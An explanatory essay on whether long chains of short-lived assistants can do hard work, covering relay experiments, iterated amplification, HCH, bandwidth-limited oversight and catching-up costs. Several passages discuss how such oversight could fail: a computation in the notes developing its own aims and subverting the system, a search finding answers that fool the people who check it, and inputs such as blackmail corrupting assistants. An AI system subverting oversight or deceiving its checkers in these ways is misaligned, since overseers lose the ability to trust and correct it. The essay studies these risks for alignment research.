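# Useful work per step in long chains of bounded assistants

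## What is a chain of bounded assistants, and what is in dispute?

A chain of bounded assistants is a way of working on a hard problem in short turns. A person, or a run of an AI model, works for a fixed time, leaves notes and stops. Another starts from those notes and does the same for the same length of time, and this continues until one of them finishes. No assistant remembers earlier turns, so the notes are the only way to pass on what earlier assistants learned. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to build AI systems that do what their operators want, became interested in such chains in the late 2010s. They disagree about how much a very long chain could do.

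In the autumn of 2018, a group of volunteer programmers played a game of this kind, based on an idea of Buck Shlegeris's. Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe it in *Solving math problems by relay*. The first player saw a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems that checks answers automatically, and had ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a shared code editor. Then a programmer who had seen none of this took over the document and editor for the next ten minutes. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for such a puzzle. The relay teams finished only a few of the puzzles.

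One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways there are to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. Suppose the first player tries small cases by hand, finds six ways for the number 5, and sees that listing them all for 100 is hopeless. Then she spots a rule. Let ways(n, m) be the number of ways to write n using no part larger than m. Any such sum either contains m or doesn't, so

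ways(n, m) = ways(n, m − 1) + ways(n − m, m).

She spends her last two minutes typing the rule and its starting values into the document, adding that the answer is ways(100, 99) and that ways(5, 4) should equal 6. The second player reads this in two minutes and starts writing the function. He doesn't need to know why the rule is right, or even which puzzle it answers.

In this example, the ten minutes are the *step budget*, and the document and code together are the *state*, which is everything the chain has recorded so far. The first player's two minutes of typing were her *handoff cost*, and the second player's two minutes of reading were his *catching-up cost*. The *net progress* of a step is how much it reduces the remaining work. If nobody makes a mistake, it equals the step budget minus the catching-up and handoff costs, so a player who reads for two minutes and writes notes for two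 makes six minutes of net progress out of ten.

Catching up can also leave a player no time for new work. In a comment under Goldhaber and Evans's post, one of the real players recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and said that in a few cases it took the whole ten minutes to read the problem and what others had tried. The same player got furthest when there was a definite next task. For instance, one puzzle needed a fast test of whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. So the time needed to catch up depends a good deal on how earlier players spent their last few minutes, as well as on the problem. Time spent on a longer handoff may save the next player at least as much time reading.

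### Why alignment researchers wanted short pieces of work

The interest in short turns comes mostly from *iterated amplification*, a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It begins with a person answering questions, whose intentions the researchers trust but whose abilities are ordinary. In the *amplification* step, that person delegates parts of a question to several copies of themselves. The group can answer harder questions than the person could alone, but it is slower. In the *distillation* step, the researchers train a model to give the group's answers directly, without going through the group's work. The model is fast, so the person can delegate to several copies of it, and this second group is stronger than the first. The researchers then train a new model on the second group's answers, and the process repeats.

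Andreas Stuhlmüller explained in a talk published by his non-profit research group, Ought (2018), that carrying out n rounds in full, with real people at every point, would take a number of workers that grows like 2ⁿ. With a distilled model at each round, only a few workers ever run at once (three in his example). He was happy to consider ways of splitting up a problem that would take an absurd amount of work in full, since nobody would run them that way. But distillation has to be faithful, and Stuhlmüller said that the machine learning of May 2018 could not achieve this and that even later methods would almost certainly fail in some domains.

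Short turns help with distillation because it needs many examples, and short examples take little time to produce. One person can produce 48 ten-minute records in an eight-hour day, while a single record of someone thinking about one problem for ten years takes ten years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the proposal, gives the same reason for the limit in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018). As he understood it, Christiano's simulated people could work only for a day because nobody could collect enough labelled cases if each had to run for a month.

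Short turns should also be easier to check. Someone who thinks about a problem for a year builds up hunches and habits that no one else can inspect. If a different person works on each piece for at most fifteen minutes and passes on only what is in writing, no hidden state can accumulate, and any bad result must come from a series of steps that people endorsed one by one. Stuhlmüller called this a better starting point, but far from a guarantee. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) draw much the same contrast for language models, which can reason end to end with a hidden internal state or in composed steps with a visible intermediate state.

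Yudkowsky was not reassured by this. He argued that if each person handles one message and nobody sees the whole, the people may be faithfully running a computation whose purpose none of them understands, and their good intentions then have no effect on it. Christiano replied that specific optimisation pressures make systems go wrong, and that he meant to keep those pressures out at every round. Their dispute is about safety, and resolving it would not settle whether the people in the chain get anything done. The two questions are connected, though, because, as a commenter under Goldhaber and Evans's post pointed out, if splitting up the work reduces ability too much, developers will have strong incentives to build AI some other way, and the safety of the split-up version won't matter much.

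### HCH, factored cognition, and the difference between a tree and a chain

Repeated amplification approximates an ideal that Christiano calls *HCH*, for "humans consulting HCH". In this thought experiment, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can then consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, without end. The purpose is to ask how far the method could get if distillation lost nothing. In a stronger variant, the copies can also talk to one another directly and read and write a shared memory, which makes it much closer to the programmers with their shared document.

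Research on *factored cognition* examines whether real problems break up in the way HCH requires. Ought uses the term for splitting sophisticated thinking into many small and mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* asks readers to imagine which questions they could answer in fifteen minutes with a computer if they could also delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of themselves, each with fifteen minutes of its own. If every copy also has 100 copies, the second level holds 10,000 assistants and the third a million. Each assistant still has only fifteen minutes, and the open question is which problems, if any, they could not solve together.

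Stuhlmüller himself gave a hard case: a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches it has usually solved dozens of easier problems and built up concepts and a feel for the subject. A crowd of people with fifteen minutes each would have to replace all of that with something explicit, and he said it wasn't entirely clear to him how.

HCH and Ought's thought experiment arrange assistants in a tree, which differs from a chain in what each assistant sees. Someone choosing where to buy a house could use either. In a tree, one assistant looks into crime in a neighbourhood and another into its prices. Neither needs to know about the other, a third combines their answers, and many can work at the same time. In a chain, the assistants work one after another, and each inherits the entire state, including the long list of neighbourhoods, the half-finished comparisons and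 the previous assistant's opinions about schools. Ought built software for both arrangements. Its *Progress update* (2018) describes Mosaic, an app for recursive question-answering, and Relay, which left people free to find their own ways of dividing the work.

A tree keeps the reading short, but whoever divides the question must write sub-questions that make sense to a stranger and then fit the answers together, all within one step budget. A chain postpones this work and lets the state grow. A chain can also work through a tree one branch at a time. This happens if relay players follow Shlegeris's suggestion to keep a stack of open tasks at the top of their notes, with each newcomer taking the topmost one. If a problem can't be understood in small pieces, assistants will have trouble writing the sub-questions in a tree or reading the notes in a chain.

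### How much may one assistant take in?

A time limit is one way to bound an assistant. Another is to limit how much the assistant may read, and people discussing iterated amplification have often had different limits in mind without noticing. William Saunders separates the two cases. (He speaks of an *overseer*, the person who receives a question and delegates parts of it, and who is a bounded assistant in the present sense.)

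With *high-bandwidth oversight*, the overseer may receive any input and has between fifteen minutes and a day to deal with it. She looks at as much of it as she can in that time, and her main task is to try to be helpful. The relay programmers were in roughly this position.

With *low-bandwidth oversight*, the overseer may see only inputs from a fixed, finite set, whether they are the original question or the answers she gets back. She can pass larger things along without looking at them, as a programmer passes a pointer to a file. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably would not. Those sizes correspond to about 27 and 100 bits, or about 10 and 38 words of ordinary English.

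The limit is this severe for safety reasons. Some texts, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a piece of blackmail, might corrupt the person reading them, and a corrupted assistant could pass the text on to others. If the set of possible inputs is small enough, researchers could hope to verify that none of them does this. But a major drawback is that the limit excludes much of what people know but can't put into words. If the set is finite, a table of the person's responses to each input could in principle replace the person, so anyone who thinks low-bandwidth oversight can solve a problem has to think that a large arrangement of lookup tables can solve it. Stuhlmüller saw the advantages of low bandwidth for automation and security, but expected the right limit to be at least slightly looser than the one- and two-sentence messages in his examples.

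The choice changes what a skeptic about chains should worry about. An assistant who may read ten pages can use up the whole turn reading them. An assistant who may read 38 words catches up in seconds, but the *working set*, the part of the state that has to be in mind at once for the next piece of work, may not fit into 38 words. An argument that a chain works, or that it can't, may therefore hold for one of these assistants and fail for the other.

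### The two views

On one view, a long enough chain can overcome the limits of each assistant, because the notes can keep growing and another assistant can always be added. People who hold this view expect a lot of waste and accept it. In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, one of them asked whether anyone really believed that 100,000 scientists, thinking for a week each, one after another, could not match one scientist thinking for a year. That allows for an *overhead factor* (the chain's total working time divided by the time one uninterrupted assistant would need) of about 1,900. Christiano, in his replies to Yudkowsky, expected that even humans with only a short time each would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions people face. He took the dispute to be about how far cognitive work can be decomposed, and he hoped to resolve it by finding simple tasks on which he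 and Yudkowsky had different intuitions and testing them by experiment.

On the other view, making the chain longer may add almost nothing. Every newcomer has to understand the earlier work before adding to it, and on a hard problem this can use up the whole turn. Another commenter under the same post imagined a scientist who spends a week digesting everything done so far, has no time left to advance it, and is replaced by another scientist who does the same. The skeptics suspect that if such a chain did make progress, it would be because its members had become "human transistors", each carrying out a tiny mechanical operation in a computation that none of them understands. They differ on how short the steps must be before the trouble starts. The commenter who brought up the transistors found it plausible that large teams of scientists with a week each could reproduce any intellectual progress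 humans have made, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each, about 190 years of thinking in total, could do what one scientist does in a week.

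## Why might a longer chain be all that is needed?

The case for long chains begins with an imaginary machine that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a long paper tape divided into squares and a head that sees one square at a time. At each step the machine reads the symbol under the head, follows a fixed table of rules, writes a symbol and moves one square left or right. Between steps it keeps only the tape and its current internal state, which is one of a fixed number. With enough steps and enough tape, machines of this kind can carry out any computation that any known computer can. Seeing only a little at each step therefore does not by itself limit what a long series of steps can do.

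Turing based the machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, and one version of his argument comes close to describing a chain of bounded assistants. He imagined someone who never does more than one step at a sitting. Before leaving, this person writes a note with enough instructions to do one more step and write the next note. The person can then forget everything else, and the argument still holds if someone else does the next step.

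### Thirteen clerks multiply 347 by 28

Suppose a line of clerks has to multiply 347 by 28. Each clerk does one operation on single digits, then leaves. They share a sheet of squared paper and a slip showing the current task, the column to work in and the carry. Every clerk knows the times table and the same short set of rules for long multiplication. The first row is 347 times 8. The second row is 347 times 2, shifted one column to the left. Adding the two rows, with blank squares counted as zero, gives the answer.

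| Clerk | Task on the slip | Digits read | Carry read | Digit written | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first row | 7 and 8 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | first row | 4 and 8 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | first row | 3 and 8 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | first row | blank and 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | second row | 7 and 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | second row | 4 and 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 7 | second row | 3 and 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | second row | blank and 2 | 0 | none | 0 |
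| 9 | total | 6 and blank | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | total | 7 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | total | 7 and 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 12 | total | 2 and 6 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 13 | total | blank and blank | 0 | none, stops | none |

The bottom row of the sheet is now 9716, the correct answer. No clerk read more than two digits, a carry, a task and a column. Multiplying two numbers of a hundred digits each would take ten thousand digit multiplications and a far bigger sheet, but each clerk would read no more than before, as long as coins on the sheet mark the place and each clerk moves them along.

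The clerks do waste time. Suppose a person working alone needs three seconds for each operation and a clerk needs fifteen, because she has to find her place and read the slip first and update it afterwards. The overhead factor is then 5, however long the numbers are. In long multiplication, catching up never takes more than a few seconds, though skeptics argue that on harder problems it uses the whole budget.

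### What the clerks need

For this to work, the clerks must read and write reliably. If each clerk independently makes a mistake once in a hundred operations, all thirteen get it right about 88% of the time. Ten thousand clerks with the same error rate would practically never all get it right. For a 90% chance of ten thousand correct operations, the error rate has to be about one in 95,000, or later clerks have to catch and correct the mistakes. Correcting mistakes was also necessary in the million-step runs that researchers have done with language models.

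The chain also needs enough steps and enough paper. The amount of paper matters because it limits how much a chain can do before it starts to repeat itself. Let S be the number of bits in everything that can change from one turn to the next, including the notes, the coins and any count of the turns so far. These bits have 2^S possible arrangements, or *configurations*. Suppose the chain is deterministic, meaning that an assistant who finds a given configuration always does the same thing with it. If any configuration comes up a second time, everything that followed it the first time will follow again, and the chain will loop forever. So a deterministic chain visits at most 2^S configurations before it halts or starts to loop.

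A chain with three bits has only eight configurations, so it reaches this limit almost at once. With 100 bits there are about 10³⁰, too many for any real chain to use up, but the chain would run out of room for the work much sooner. The product of two 20-digit numbers can have 40 digits, which take about 133 bits to store, so 100 bits couldn't hold the answer. Real people aren't deterministic, and a newcomer may break out of a loop by trying something different. But if there is no room to record what earlier people tried, this depends on luck.

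The argument also requires that somebody has already worked out the rules, as they had for the clerks doing long multiplication. A Turing machine can compute anything computable only if it has the right table of rules or the right program on its tape, and nobody has either for an open research problem. If the clerks can at least recognise a correct answer, they can try every possible answer in order. But there are about 10¹⁴³¹ texts of a thousand characters, even with an alphabet of only 27. The universality argument therefore shows that seeing only a little at each step doesn't make any computable problem impossible, but it gives no reason to think that a chain of practical length will solve such problems.

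### How much paper is enough?

Williams (2025) proved, in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, that about √(t log t) units of storage are enough for any computation of t steps. For the previous fifty years, the best general bound was about t / log t, proved by John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant. That is only slightly better than storage proportional to t, which one might expect to need because each step may write something that a later step has to read. For a computation of a trillion steps, leaving out constant factors, the old bound is about 25 billion units of storage and the new one about 6 million.

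The proof treats a long computation much like a relay, cutting it into turns of b steps each and the machine's tapes into blocks of b squares. The head can't travel far in b steps, so one turn can be worked out from the machine's state at the start of the turn and the contents of a few blocks of tape. Some earlier turn left each of those blocks as it is, so the result of the last turn depends on a handful of earlier results, each of which depends on a handful of others, and so on back to the beginning. This gives a tree about t/b levels high, with a result of about b bits at every node.

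The obvious way to evaluate the tree is to keep some partial results at every level. This takes about (t/b) × b = t bits, so it saves nothing. But James Cook and Ian Mertz had recently found a method that uses the same b bits of working space again at every level and needs only about log b extra bits per level to keep its place. The total is then about

b + (t/b) log b.

As the turns get longer, the first term grows and the second shrinks. They balance when b is about √(t log t), which gives the theorem.

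The method saves memory but takes an enormous amount of time. It throws results away and recomputes them when needed, so it works through the same turn many times. It also has to do more than run each turn, because Cook and Mertz's method needs values of a polynomial that agrees with the turn's result on ordinary inputs but also takes other inputs. Williams puts the time for computing one such value at 2^Θ(b), which is exponential in the length of the turn. For a computation of only 10,000 steps, b is about 365, again without constant factors, and 2³⁶⁵ is roughly 10¹¹⁰. One of the open questions at the end of the paper is whether some method could save a useful amount of memory with a smaller increase in time.

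So the theorem is of little practical help to anyone running a chain, who would do better to allow longer notes. It does show that a chain may be able to solve a problem in principle even when its notes seem far too short. But the theorem covers machines that move along tapes, and Williams doesn't know how to extend it to computers that can jump to any address in memory, except when the order of the jumps can be worked out in advance.

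A corollary of the theorem is more favourable to long chains. For any large enough n, there are problems that a machine can solve with about n memory but that take at least nearly n² steps. On these problems, a chain with a small notebook can use many more steps than the number of symbols the notebook can hold.

### A hundred thousand scientists

Everyone in the debate accepts that clerks can multiply, but they disagree about research, where nobody has written the rules in advance. In the comments under *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, one reader gave the example of working out how to upload a human mind to a computer and run it at 10,000 times normal speed. He argued that solving this problem would take the equivalent of at least a year of general reasoning by a competent scientist, however people split it up, and that with short turns this reasoning would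 have to happen in a machine made of people. In response, Christiano evidently asked the question about 100,000 scientists with a week each against one with a year.

Christiano could imagine the 100,000 falling short on problems that call for unusual creativity or for complex concepts that people have to handle by intuition, or when each assistant receives less than 100 bits of input. But he couldn't see how they would fall short on mind uploading if each person has a week. A scientist working on that problem would consider several approaches. She would judge each one by examining its separate steps and the constraints it has to meet, and by modeling the processes involved. She would build each model by comparing hypotheses, and check each hypothesis against many separate observations. Different people could take on pieces of the work at every level, though with some loss of efficiency.

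Some knowledge is still too large for one person to absorb in one turn, and Christiano proposed spreading it over many people. In his example, a theory says that reality is the one thing that satisfies both condition A and condition B, and a different person is responsible for each condition. Suppose engineers want to know why a bridge collapsed, and a correct explanation has to fit both the vibration records and the damage to the bolts. One person studies the records and another studies the bolts. A third proposes an explanation and asks each of them whether it fits their evidence. She needs to understand only her own proposal and their short replies, not the records or the bolts.

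Such a group might be able to store a theory without being able to do much with it. Christiano asked for examples of things that one person can do with knowledge in her head but a group can't do when the knowledge is spread across its members, and he discussed two candidates himself. The first is sudden creative insight, which he thought a group could replace by searching through many proposed solutions and checking each. The second is a skill that someone has acquired through long training and can't pass on in a note, so the group would have to learn it from scratch. He accepted this loss because he was asking whether the group would handle new information well as it came in, and he didn't need it to start out with everything an expert knows.

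Christiano also claimed that people can quite easily distribute anything they can state formally, such as calculus. On this view, intuition lets a mathematician quickly reach results she could also have reached slowly by formal steps. This seems right for using calculus. It is less clear for inventing calculus, when there are no formal steps yet, and the slow route could take anywhere from ten times as long to longer than the age of the universe. Christiano called it an open question whether distributing the state across many people would work.

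Nobody has run the experiment, so his question about the scientists appeals to judgement. How persuasive it is depends on how the waste grows. If the 100,000 scientists lose a constant share of each week, as the clerks lose a constant share of each turn, their 1,900-fold advantage in working time is far more than they need. But if the time needed to catch up grows with everything their predecessors have found, it could use up any such advantage.

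### Can everything pass through a narrow handoff?

A more technical objection appeared in the comments under *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a post about handing AI safety research over to AI systems. As a concrete example, the post proposes an AI that simulates Eliezer Yudkowsky working for three months. Many copies of this simulation would together produce what he might produce in six months. The copies would use that output to build a simulation of him working for six months, which would build a longer one, and so on up to many decades.

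The objection came from a commenter, apparently the alignment researcher John Wentworth. He pointed out that in some computations each step needs the result of the one before, so adding workers side by side doesn't speed them up much unless there are exponentially many workers. This is a problem for trees that a chain avoids. But he added that if the simulated researchers work one after another, there is a tight bottleneck between each and the next. He thought there are presumably plenty of circuits (networks of logic gates, each of which combines a few bits into one) that nobody can implement with such a bottleneck every n steps.

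Whether he is right depends on what is limited. If it is the amount that one assistant reads, the clerks' method already works for any circuit. Taking the gates in order, each clerk reads the values coming into one gate, works out its output and writes it on the sheet. The sheet may hold millions of intermediate values, but no clerk reads more than a few of them.

The objection is much stronger if instead the entire store is small. Suppose one half of a circuit produces 1,000 bits, the other half needs all of them, and the notes have room for 100. The straightforward method then fails, but another method may in principle need much less storage. By the same theorem about memory, a circuit of s gates, each with a limited number of inputs, can be evaluated in about √s bits of working memory, times some logarithmic factors, if the circuit diagram and the original input stay available to read.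 For a million gates, √s is 1,000. But the assistants would have to keep discarding intermediate values and recomputing them, which would again take impractically long. So the objection probably holds for many circuits when the chain has a small fixed notebook and a realistic number of steps, although the commenter didn't name such a circuit.

It also has some force against chains with plenty of paper, because a longer and more thoughtful turn leaves more to hand over. A clerk who evaluates one gate has only the output to pass on, and she can write it down in a second. A researcher who has worked for three months has half-formed ideas, a sense of which approaches are hopeless, and much else that the next three months of work would draw on. Anything she doesn't put in the notes is lost.

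The commenter answered his own objection by suggesting that each simulated researcher do the work of a single logic gate, or something similarly trivial. The proposer replied that his scheme was probably "very suboptimal" and that he didn't expect safety to scale efficiently this way. He had wanted to illustrate how safety could survive several handovers from one AI to the next.

### The price of very small steps

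The one-gate method has a consequence that most people in this debate don't want. If a scientist's brain is a physical system that a computer could simulate, then clerks with enough paper could also simulate it by hand, one operation at a time, and would eventually produce whatever the scientist would have produced. The clerks would only carry out each operation reliably, while the simulated scientist did all the thinking. The commenter acknowledged this drawback of his solution, since a system made of safe parts need not be safe as a whole.

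Yudkowsky illustrated his own version of this worry with the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows only English sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside receive sensible answers in Chinese, although the man understands none of them. Searle used this to argue about whether computers understand anything, while Yudkowsky was interested in what the man can control. If the room orders a meal in Chinese, the man has no say in what arrives, because he doesn't know he is ordering one. Similarly, the clerks can't tell whether 9716 is the price of a shipment of rice or the range setting for a gun. Letting them refuse, or write a different digit when they disapprove, wouldn't help, because they have nothing to base the decision on.

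To test whether a chain could avoid this, Yudkowsky asked how a series of assistants could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that relies on calculus and has no simple everyday metaphor. Each assistant starts out knowing only arithmetic, is clever enough to understand algebra by the end of a day, and stops after that day. The only way he could see was for them to operate a machine whose thinking none of them understood, and he compared them to an immortal dog trained for the same job.

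Christiano agreed that well-meaning assistants can end up running a harmful computation, but he hoped that other assistants would notice. If a process carried out in the notes developed its own aims and tried to subvert the system, it would have to work out how, and that reasoning would be somewhere in the notes. Assistants could look for it, provided that people can also split the task of understanding it into small pieces, but Yudkowsky doubted that understanding can be split up this way. Christiano acknowledged a similar weakness in his replacement for creative insight, a powerful search through possible solutions. The search may find a solution that fools the people who check it, so the approach depends on how secure the checking is.

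Ordinary organisations suggest that people given small tasks don't always act like transistors, with no understanding of the whole. Another commenter under Yudkowsky's post observed that companies achieve things far beyond any one employee, and that they behave only moderately badly because their executives understand the whole picture fairly well, though they lack most of the detail. A chain has no executives, so an assistant can have the whole picture only if it is in the notes and the assistant has time to read it.

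In a comment that is evidently his, Christiano thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break up a task like Yudkowsky's into tiny pieces in a way that looked fair, without acting as transistors. He predicted good demonstrations within one to two years. When someone asked two years later whether these had appeared, he answered that they probably had not. There had been reasonable progress on easier questions, but it was much slower than he had hoped.

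A chain can avoid the safety problem by giving each assistant a piece of work large enough to make sense of. An assistant with a week can find out what the project is for and object if she doesn't like it. However, she has to read much more before she starts than an assistant who is given only two digits and a carry.

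## Why might each step have nothing left after catching up?

A newcomer to a chain has to read what earlier assistants wrote and know enough about the subject to understand it. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky describes assistants who each work for one day and are supposed to invent Hessian-free optimisation. Their obstacle is background knowledge, because a day is barely long enough for them to learn algebra.

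Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, often millions of numbers, to reduce its errors. This goes better if one knows how the slope of the error changes in every direction, which is recorded in a table called the Hessian. For a million weights the table would have a trillion entries, so the Hessian-free method never writes it out. Instead, it computes the table's effect on one direction at a time, which takes only a few times as much computation as finding the slope, and combines a series of these results into one good adjustment.

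Even if earlier assistants had left a clear calculus textbook, the thousandth assistant in the chain couldn't follow it in the morning, because it uses algebra and she knows only arithmetic. By evening she could start it, but then her day is over, and the next assistant also arrives knowing only arithmetic. Catching up uses her whole step budget, and the millionth assistant will be no better off unless there is a route from arithmetic to calculus that takes less than a day. Yudkowsky mentioned textbooks that someone could read in a day, and remarked that assistants who could send each other only text, without illustrations, would be worse at producing them.

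He picked this method because he thought no metaphor would get around the problem. Anyone who has been in a car can picture a second derivative as something like acceleration, but he could see no obvious comparison that would explain Hessian-free optimisation well enough for someone without calculus to use it in an engineering design. Even if one existed, a person without calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

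Much of the difficulty comes from how little these assistants know at the start. A mathematician with a single day would arrive knowing calculus and could spend the morning on the problem. Yudkowsky made the assistants weak because he understood the realistic version of the proposal to begin with assistants less intelligent than an average person. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 and one day each would ever invent fire or the wheel. But more intelligent assistants could run into the same trouble later. If a problem is hard enough, solving it may require a theory that nobody has invented yet and that takes longer than one turn to learn, which would leave mathematicians in the same position as the algebra students.

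Christiano hoped to settle such questions by experiment, but he couldn't run this one because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He expected to manage tasks that seemed even harder to him, but he didn't know which tasks Yudkowsky would accept as harder. Rohin Shah, who summarised the exchange for his alignment research newsletter, had a weak intuition that many important tasks don't decompose easily. He too was optimistic that experiments would settle the question.

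### A week of reading

One commenter imagined scientists who spend their whole week reading. They know as much as ordinary scientists do, but they run out of time because their predecessors have learned so much about this particular problem. The argument depends on how much information a search for a solution has to retain.

Sometimes a step has to remember very little. The commenter's example was the simplex method, a standard way to find the best plan when resources are limited. Suppose a workshop has 100 planks and 80 hours of labour. A table takes two planks and one hour and earns £30, while a chair takes one plank and one hour and earns £20. The method starts from a plan to make nothing and moves to a plan to make 50 tables, which uses all the planks and earns £1,500. At each stage it keeps a grid of numbers called a *tableau*, which has fifteen entries here. A newcomer can read from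 the tableau that each chair would replace half a table and add £5, and that there are enough hours for 60 chairs. She can make the change without knowing the earlier plans. The new plan is 20 tables and 60 chairs, which earns £1,800, and the new tableau shows that no plan would earn more. A bigger workshop would need a bigger tableau, but the tableau wouldn't grow from one step to the next.

The commenter suggested that in other searches the state is *wide*, meaning that the searcher has to keep in mind where she is, where she has been, and what she concluded about where to go next. Someone breaking a cipher in which each letter stands for another might be in this position. Her current guess at the key is only 26 letters long, but she also remembers that reading Q as T gave three plausible words and one impossible one, that the impossible one might be a name, and that she dropped this idea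 only because another looked better. If the better-looking idea fails, she can return to this one. A newcomer who has only the 26 letters will probably repeat her mistakes.

The same thing can happen when several assistants explore different branches of a problem. In a chess program that looks ahead, one assistant could examine a position, pass the positions that might follow it to other assistants, and report a single value back. This works well as long as the branches are unrelated. But suppose an assistant examining a queen sacrifice notices that the opponent's king has no escape square. That matters in many other branches, and the value she reports doesn't include it. The commenter pointed out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, avoids this problem because it uses a neural network to pick out promising moves, and the network learns only between games. Every assistant could carry a copy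 of that network. A player whose judgement improved during a game would need a way to share what it learned across branches.

The commenter suspected that the most interesting problems in science and engineering have wide state that nobody can easily compress. The first scientist in the chain would have nothing to read, so the chain would make progress at first, then slow down as the record grew, until reading took up the whole week. The commenter based this suspicion on an intuition about what research is like and gave no example of a research problem that behaves this way.

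### Which knowledge is hard to spread out?

Christiano (the comment is evidently his) replied that assistants can do without connections across branches. If an assistant needs to know what another branch found, other assistants can redo that whole branch as part of answering her question. That is true in principle, but it can take a great deal of work. Suppose two lines of investigation each build on their own latest result and the other's for twenty rounds. If the assistants write every result down, they do forty pieces of work. If they redo everything that each result depends on, a single result in the last round takes about a million. Shared notes avoid this repetition, but assistants have to spend time reading them.

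Some of the record may not be worth reading, though. The commenter had objected that a search by trial and error needs a way to make different assistants try different solutions, and Christiano answered that they can pick at random. If one of a million possible solutions is right, going through them in order takes about 500,000 tries on average, and guessing at random, with no record of the failures, takes about a million. So forgetting every failure only doubles the work if each failure rules out only one guess. Forgetting adds far more work when each failure rules out many guesses, as in a game where the players hear whether each guess was too high or too low. With that information, twenty guesses are enough to find a number between one and a million. Even then, a newcomer needs to know only two numbers, the highest and lowest that are still possible.

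Christiano therefore asked which kinds of state are incompressible, and whether modern science has produced any. The exchange ends there, so he got no example. His question shows a gap in the argument, since there can be a lot of state without any one person needing much of it. The codebreaker could leave a list of everything she tried, with a line about each guess, and a newcomer thinking about Q could read only the line about Q. It is harder when the newcomer can't tell which lines matter without reading them all, though an index helps if whoever wrote it foresaw the question.

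His claim that people can distribute anything formal partly answers Yudkowsky's challenge. Someone who knows only algebra can follow the rule "multiply by the power, then reduce the power by one" and find that x³ has the slope 3x², without knowing what a slope is. Similarly, Yudkowsky's assistants could carry out Hessian-free optimisation if somebody gave them the procedure, because every step reduces to arithmetic. They would have almost nothing to catch up on. But they were supposed to invent the method, which is harder than following it, as it is with calculus.

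### Seven hundred years of research

Another commenter thought that a great deal depends on the length of the turn, and recommended an old story for thinking about it. The story is evidently *Ars Longa, Vita Brevis* (2017), from the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex. In it, a guild of alchemists refuses to interrupt its studies for a few weeks to save a dying prince. One alchemist explains the refusal by describing an imaginary science. A student can learn it in a tenth of the time it took to discover, but nobody can add to it without first knowing all of it, or divide it with a colleague. Each scholar has 70 years and leaves a book for the next.

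| Scholar | Years spent reading | Years of new research | Total research so far, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 2nd | 7 | 63 | 133 |
| 3rd | 13.3 | 56.7 | 189.7 |
| 10th | 42.9 | 27.1 | 455.9 |
| 50th | 69.6 | 0.4 | 696.4 |
| 100th | almost 70 | 0.002 | 699.98 |

Each scholar in the story adds a tenth less research than the one before, so the total approaches 700 years but never reaches it. (The story gives the third scholar 66.7 years of research, but with the time he spends catching up, that would come to 80 years.) The hundredth scholar has about 18 hours left for research at the end of his life, which is why the alchemists can't spare any time for the prince.

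The step budget here is 70 years, and catching up takes a tenth as long as all the research done so far. Progress stops when catching up fills the whole budget, so the limit is ten times the budget, or 700 years of research. By the same rule, the 100,000 scientists with a week each could never accumulate more than ten weeks of research together, far less than one scientist could do in a year, and adding another million scientists wouldn't help. To match that year, each newcomer would have to learn the earlier work more than 52 times as fast as the others discovered it. With thirty minutes each, the limit would be five hours.

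The commenter expected newcomers to do much better than that. Even if the rest of the group had done decades or centuries of reasoning, a scientist might learn the results in a day or two and have several days of the week left for new work. This estimate is bold, and the commenter put a question mark after it. To learn the results of even fifty years of research in two days, newcomers would have to learn about 9,000 times as fast as the others discovered.

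Catching up may take much less time than the original work did, because a lot of research goes into attempts that fail, and a newcomer may need only a sentence about each. Students now learn in a year or two the calculus that many mathematicians took roughly two centuries to put on a firm footing. But somebody has to write the textbook, and good ones usually appear long after the discoveries, while members of a chain would need a good account of each week's work by the following week.

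If catching up takes two days, a scientist with a five-day week has three left for new work. Someone with thirty minutes gets through about 3% of the reading, and the next person starts again at the first page. Adding more people wouldn't help, because none of them would finish the reading. The commenter could therefore consistently be optimistic about a week and pessimistic about half an hour. But the two days are a guess, and the commenter admitted to not having thought carefully about the cutoff between the two. That cutoff will also differ between problems, since a relay player who only had to write a test for prime numbers could start almost at once.

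Slate Star Codex describes one way to raise the limit. Editors, whom the alchemist calls redactors, rewrite each book with better analogies and diagrams until a student can learn the subject in a twentieth of the time it took to discover. That doubles the limit to 1,400 years. But redactors can rewrite only what they understand, so they have to do the same reading as everyone else and also learn to teach. The guild therefore trains several kinds of teacher. One has spent decades learning to write textbooks and can make the first ten years of the subject seem easy, while another writes less well but knows more advanced material.

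A chain could copy this by having every tenth assistant only improve the notes. This would be worthwhile if it saved the other nine more than one turn's worth of reading in total.

### Must a researcher know everything?

The limit of 700 years depends on two assumptions that the alchemist admits don't hold for architecture. People can make discoveries in architecture without mastering all of it, and one architect can work on walls while another works on windows. In his view, subjects differ in how much someone has to know before discovering anything, and in how far people can specialise.

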